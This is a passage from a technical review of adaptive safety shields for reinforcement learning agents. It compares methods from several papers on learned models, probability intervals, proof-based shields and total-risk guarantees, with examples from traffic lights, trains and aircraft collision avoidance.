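The adaptive shields may have interfered far more often, since Deixelberger plots their interference rates on a scale that goes up to 60%. A system that ignored the controller's commands would differ from an evenly alternating program about half the time. At interference rates near 50%, the shield would in effect be running the lights itself, although the method assumes that the controller runs them most of the time.

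Neither account reports repeated runs with different random traffic, so the small differences between values of λ could easily be due to chance. The collapse of the unshielded lights is probably too large to be explained that way.

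## Later work on shields that adapt

Several of the paper's authors kept working on shields with incomplete models, but in two publications from 2022 they limited the risk of a safety violation instead of minimising an average cost. *Automata Learning meets Shielding* (Tappler, Pranger and colleagues, 2022), which shares four of its six authors with the 2021 paper, drops the assumption that the designer knows which transitions are possible. An agent starts exploring without a model and records its paths. A learning algorithm turns these records into an MDP of the safety-relevant part of the environment, from which the program computes a probability-threshold shield. The agent then explores further under that shield, and the cycle repeats.

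In tests on grid worlds with slippery floors, the learned models became more accurate as the agent explored, and the resulting shields prevented many violations. But the agent has no protection during its first exploration, because the program builds the first shield from records of that exploration.

Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, address the size of the model with a method they describe as a direct extension of the threshold shields of Jansen and colleagues. It suits systems that make decisions only occasionally, such as a robot that chooses a direction at the end of a corridor. While the robot is still in the corridor, the program works out where other moving agents could be when the robot gets there and computes the risk of each choice, so it never has to analyse situations that cannot arise soon. The method would probably fail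 if every state required a decision, as at the traffic junction, where the shield sets the light every second.

The team tested this method on a two-player version of the game Snake. Agents with a shield did better during training, but in most experiments the policies they learned were less safe than those of agents trained without one. An agent that never experiences the consequences of a bad move is less likely to learn to avoid it. The shield therefore has to stay in place after training, which makes it more important to keep its model up to date.

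In November 2025, members of the group still described inaccurate models as an open problem. In their survey in *Communications of the ACM*, Könighofer and colleagues warn that a shield offers no protection from a danger that its model leaves out or wrongly treats as harmless. The unsolved problems they name include how to get a trustworthy model and how to keep guarantees valid as the world changes. The survey's five authors include Pranger, but they do not cite the 2021 paper. They credit Avni and colleagues with the idea of penalizing a shield for interfering, and mention that idea only in connection with goals that an agent must eventually reach.

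### Intervals instead of single estimates

Brorholt and colleagues cite the 2021 paper, and Jansen is an author of both papers. They base their shield on a more recent shield for learning from fixed datasets, and do not call their method an extension of the 2021 one. They accurately describe the traffic method as building a finite abstraction from past observations. But they list it among shields with probabilistic safety guarantees, which is misleading because the traffic shields do not limit the probability of any event.

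Their own shield does have such a limit. By default, it is 5% over the next 100 steps, with a fallback margin of one percentage point. They assume that transition probabilities are fixed, and that the designer knows which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. The program counts transitions while a reinforcement learning agent explores, and recomputes the shield every 1,000 episodes.

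The main difference from the traffic method lies in the estimates. Most versions of the new method give each transition probability an interval, which narrows as observations accumulate. The default estimator starts with a prior interval and gives it the weight of a few observations. Suppose the prior interval for a fatal slip is 10% to 50% and has the weight of 10 observations. If the agent then slips in 7 of 40 attempts, the new lower and upper ends are

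(10 × 0.1 + 7) / (10 + 40) = 16% and (10 × 0.5 + 7) / (10 + 40) = 24%.

After 70 slips in 400 attempts, the interval is about 17% to 18%.

The designer has to decide how the shield should treat an interval. Brorholt and colleagues give the example of an action whose risk lies between 10% and 30%, when the acceptable risk is at most 20%. A robust shield uses the worst case, 30%, and blocks the action, while an optimistic shield uses 10% and allows it. In the slip example, a robust shield with a limit of 20% would block the action after 40 attempts but allow it after 400.

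The default intervals come without a statistical guarantee. Another estimator uses Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far an observed frequency is likely to lie from the true probability. With the settings in the experiments, the probability that every interval contains the true value is at least 90%. This guarantee takes a lot of data. The traffic junction with cut-offs of 3 has 1,024 combinations of state and light setting, with 80,000 possible transitions between them. To estimate every probability to within five percentage points with this confidence, the program would need about 2,900 observations of each combination. Even if all combinations came up equally often, this would take 34 days at one observation per second, and traffic patterns would change long before then.

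Brorholt and colleagues also tested an estimator that, like the traffic method, produces a single number for each probability. Its prior is equivalent to nine observations of every possible outcome. So if an action can end either safely or in disaster, the estimated risk starts at 50% and falls to 5% only after 162 safe outcomes in a row. In one of the test environments, an agent with this estimator hardly ever left the area around its starting point.

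When the starting probabilities are equal, the traffic shield lets every command through at first, whereas a threshold shield may classify every action as too dangerous.

### How caution can block learning

A robust shield can prevent the agent from collecting the data that would make the shield less strict. It blocks actions that many observations show to be dangerous, but it also blocks actions the agent has hardly tried, because their intervals are still wide. If the agent never tries such an action, its interval stays wide and the shield keeps blocking it.

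Brorholt and colleagues get around this by letting the agent ignore the shield some of the time. At each training step, the agent has a 5% chance of picking a random action from all those available, including the blocked ones. When the team restricted random choices to allowed actions, the agent stopped trying new actions once the shield had found an acceptable route. In two of the five environments, it then missed more rewarding routes. The unshielded steps make the method hard to use where a single mistake during training would be disastrous.

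Caution did not always make the final policy safer either. In a simulation of aircraft avoiding a collision, the agent settled early on an imperfect route. Repeated use narrowed the intervals along that route, so it looked safer than alternatives the agent had rarely tried. The shield then kept the agent on it, even though a safer route may have existed.

### Results in five environments

The team tested 21 configurations and repeated each run 100 times. Besides the aircraft simulation, the environments were:

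- **antlion**, in which an ant has to get around a predator;
- **sinkholes**, a field of holes with several goals;
- **crossroads**, with a choice between a safe road and a more rewarding but dangerous one;
- **gravity**, in which the agent collects rewards near a gravity well without falling in.

The benefit of a shield was clearest in the gravity environment. Without one, the final policy ended in an unsafe state in 99.2% of episodes, although the agent received a penalty for each violation during training. A shield computed from the true probabilities reduced this to 4.5%, and the default adaptive shield to about 4%. But because the adaptive shield had to estimate the model, its average reward was 8.3, less than half the 19.9 for the shield that used the true probabilities.

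The interval between updates also affected safety. The table gives the probability that the final policy produces an unsafe episode.

| Episodes between updates | Aircraft | Antlion | Sinkholes | Crossroads | Gravity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 12.9% | 9.7% | 5.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 500 | 10.5% | 11.0% | 4.1% | 0.0% | 1.9% |
| 1,000 | 8.3% | 4.5% | 3.6% | 0.0% | 3.9% |
| 1,500 | 7.8% | 3.7% | 3.6% | 0.0% | 3.5% |
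| 2,000 | 7.0% | 4.0% | 3.6% | 0.0% | 8.2% |

Updating more often made the policy less safe in three environments. In one of these, the antlion environment, average reward also fell from about 6 when updating every 1,500 episodes to about −11 when updating every 250. A likely reason is that an early update relies on few observations and commits the agent to whichever route it tried first. In the gravity environment, updating more often made the policy safer, but the average reward was negative at the 250-episode interval, where safety was perfect. No single interval was best in every environment, so an engineer cannot assume that updating a shield more often will improve it.

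In the aircraft environment, the risk exceeded 5% at every update interval. The shield rarely found an action that met the limit, so it mostly used its fallback rule, which lets the agent take on up to one percentage point of extra risk at each step. An aircraft episode has 20 steps, so even with a perfect model, the total risk could be up to 20 percentage points above the lowest achievable risk.

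The number of steps the shield looks ahead, called its horizon, mattered most where danger builds up slowly. In the gravity environment, the risk was 47.1% with a horizon of 6 steps, 13.2% with 50, about 4% with 100 and 1.5% with 200. The average reward fell from 24.6 to 1.2 over the same range. In the crossroads environment, the agent took the dangerous road at every horizon up to 75 steps, and 40.1% of episodes ended in an unsafe state. It took the safe road at horizons of 100 steps (the full length of the road) or more.

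Replacing the shield also disrupted the agent's learning. In three environments, the average reward dropped after the first update and then recovered. Könighofer and colleagues point out in their survey that reinforcement learning algorithms keep their convergence guarantees under a shield only if the shield stays fixed. After a change, the same choice by the agent can have a different effect. If a learned traffic controller kept training under the 2021 method, its shield would change every 500 steps.

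Brorholt and colleagues do not address changing environments, the problem that motivated the traffic shields. Their method never discounts old observations, so if the environment changed after a long run, the intervals would be narrow and wrong. The traffic method can adapt to a change but does not account for the uncertainty in its estimates. Combining the two would mean discounting old observations, which would widen the intervals and make a robust shield more restrictive.

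### Shields that rest on proofs

*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* by Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) comes from a separate line of research. It builds on a method that Platzer, one of its four authors, developed with Fulton. That method uses a theorem prover to establish which actions are safe. In the 2025 paper, an expert writes equations for the system, leaving some quantities unknown, and proves with the help of software that the shield is safe whenever certain bounds on those quantities hold. While the system runs, the program uses measurements to tighten the bounds.

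One of their examples is a train that has to stop before a fixed point on a track of unknown slope. A train with speed v and a guaranteed braking rate b needs a distance of v²/(2b) to stop. Suppose the train travels at 20 m/s and its brakes can slow it by 1 m/s² on level track. If the only known limit is that a downhill slope reduces braking by at most 0.5 m/s², the shield has to reserve 400 metres. If measurements show that the slope reduces braking by at most 0.1 m/s², 222 metres are enough, and the shield can let the train go faster for longer.

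Measurements contain noise, so any bound the program derives from them could be wrong. Feng and colleagues handle this with a safety budget, the total probability of failure that the designer accepts, for example one in a million. Each time the program derives a bound, it subtracts the probability that the bound is wrong from the budget. When too little budget remains, the program stops deriving new bounds and keeps the ones it has. The shield is then no less safe, but it can no longer use new measurements to become less strict.

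The agent can learn when to use the budget and which measurements to combine. It must make these choices without seeing the measured values, because otherwise it could keep the favourable readings and discard the rest. For a similar reason, it cannot reuse a measurement at a later control step.

The train example also has a counterpart to the traffic method's forgetting factor, λ. A slope measured at one point is a weaker guide to the track further on, so the shield loosens its bound as the train moves. The expert specifies how quickly the slope's effect can change. If it can change by at most 0.001 m/s² per metre, a bound of 0.1 m/s² becomes 0.2 m/s² after 100 metres. The proof covers this loosening. In the traffic method, λ is not based on how quickly traffic can change.

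Feng and colleagues compared each adaptive shield with the same shield without adaptation, a comparison that the traffic experiments lacked. The table gives the average return, which measures how well the agent did its task, and the average number of crashes during training without a shield.

| Task | Return, no shield | Return, fixed shield | Return, adaptive shield | Crashes, no shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
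| Train on one hilly track | 8.3 | 5.5 | 7.0 | 110.7 |
| Train on varied tracks, irregular slopes | 10.0 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 102.7 |
| Train on varied tracks, noisier sensors | 9.5 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 94.3 |
| Robot looking for a bridge at night | 3.9 | −5.0 | 4.2 | 325.7 |
| Aircraft avoiding a collision | 6.7 | 4.5 | 6.6 | 987.0 |

No agent with a shield crashed, whether the shield adapted or not. The proof guaranteed safety from the start, so adaptation improved only performance. In the bridge task, the robot could not succeed with the fixed shield, because the shield prevented it from crossing until it had found the bridge.

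The absence of crashes is weak evidence that failures are as rare as the guarantee requires. In four of the five settings, the allowed failure probability was one in ten million per episode, which would take far more episodes to test. Support for that figure comes from the proof, which holds only if the expert's assumptions about the system and the sensor noise are right. Writing such a model also takes expert knowledge, and some of the proofs may need manual work. Doing the same for traffic would be difficult because no physical law limits how quickly drivers change their routes.

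### What a guarantee on total risk requires

Heck and colleagues also cite the 2021 paper as an example of adapting a model through abstraction refinement. That description fits the growing cut-offs but leaves out the learned probabilities. They write that methods of this kind, combined with their own shields, could provide provable safety if there are formal guarantees on the model's accuracy, but the traffic method has no such guarantee.

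If the guarantee existed, the two risks would add. Suppose a set of intervals contains the true probabilities with 90% probability, and a shield keeps the total risk at or below 5% for every model within those intervals. The overall probability of failure is then at most 10% + 5% = 15%. To bring that total down to 5%, the designer would have to lower both the 10% and the 5%, and collect more data.

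Even with a perfect model, a shield has to block many actions to guarantee a limit on total risk. In one drone delivery task, Heck and colleagues set the limit at 20%. Without a shield, an agent that ignored safety reached a bad state with probability 24%. A shield that checked each action separately allowed every action, so the risk stayed at 24%. A shield that accepted no avoidable risk allowed only 21% of the agent's actions. Their online shield, which becomes less strict as it observes the agent, allowed 54% and kept the risk at about 16%.

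The online shield changes only between episodes because updating it after every step can make the system unsafe, even if each individual shield would be safe. Heck and colleagues prove this result, which matters for any shield that adapts during operation. In their example with two branches, a safe shield can allow the fatal action on only one of them. A shield updated during the run could allow the fatal action on whichever branch the system enters, and the system would then always fail.

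Replacing the shield only at the end of an episode prevents this, but a traffic junction runs continuously. To limit the total risk, an engineer could treat each day as an episode and replace the shield at night, when the roads are almost empty. The shield would then be up to a day out of date, too slow to respond to an accident or a blocked highway.
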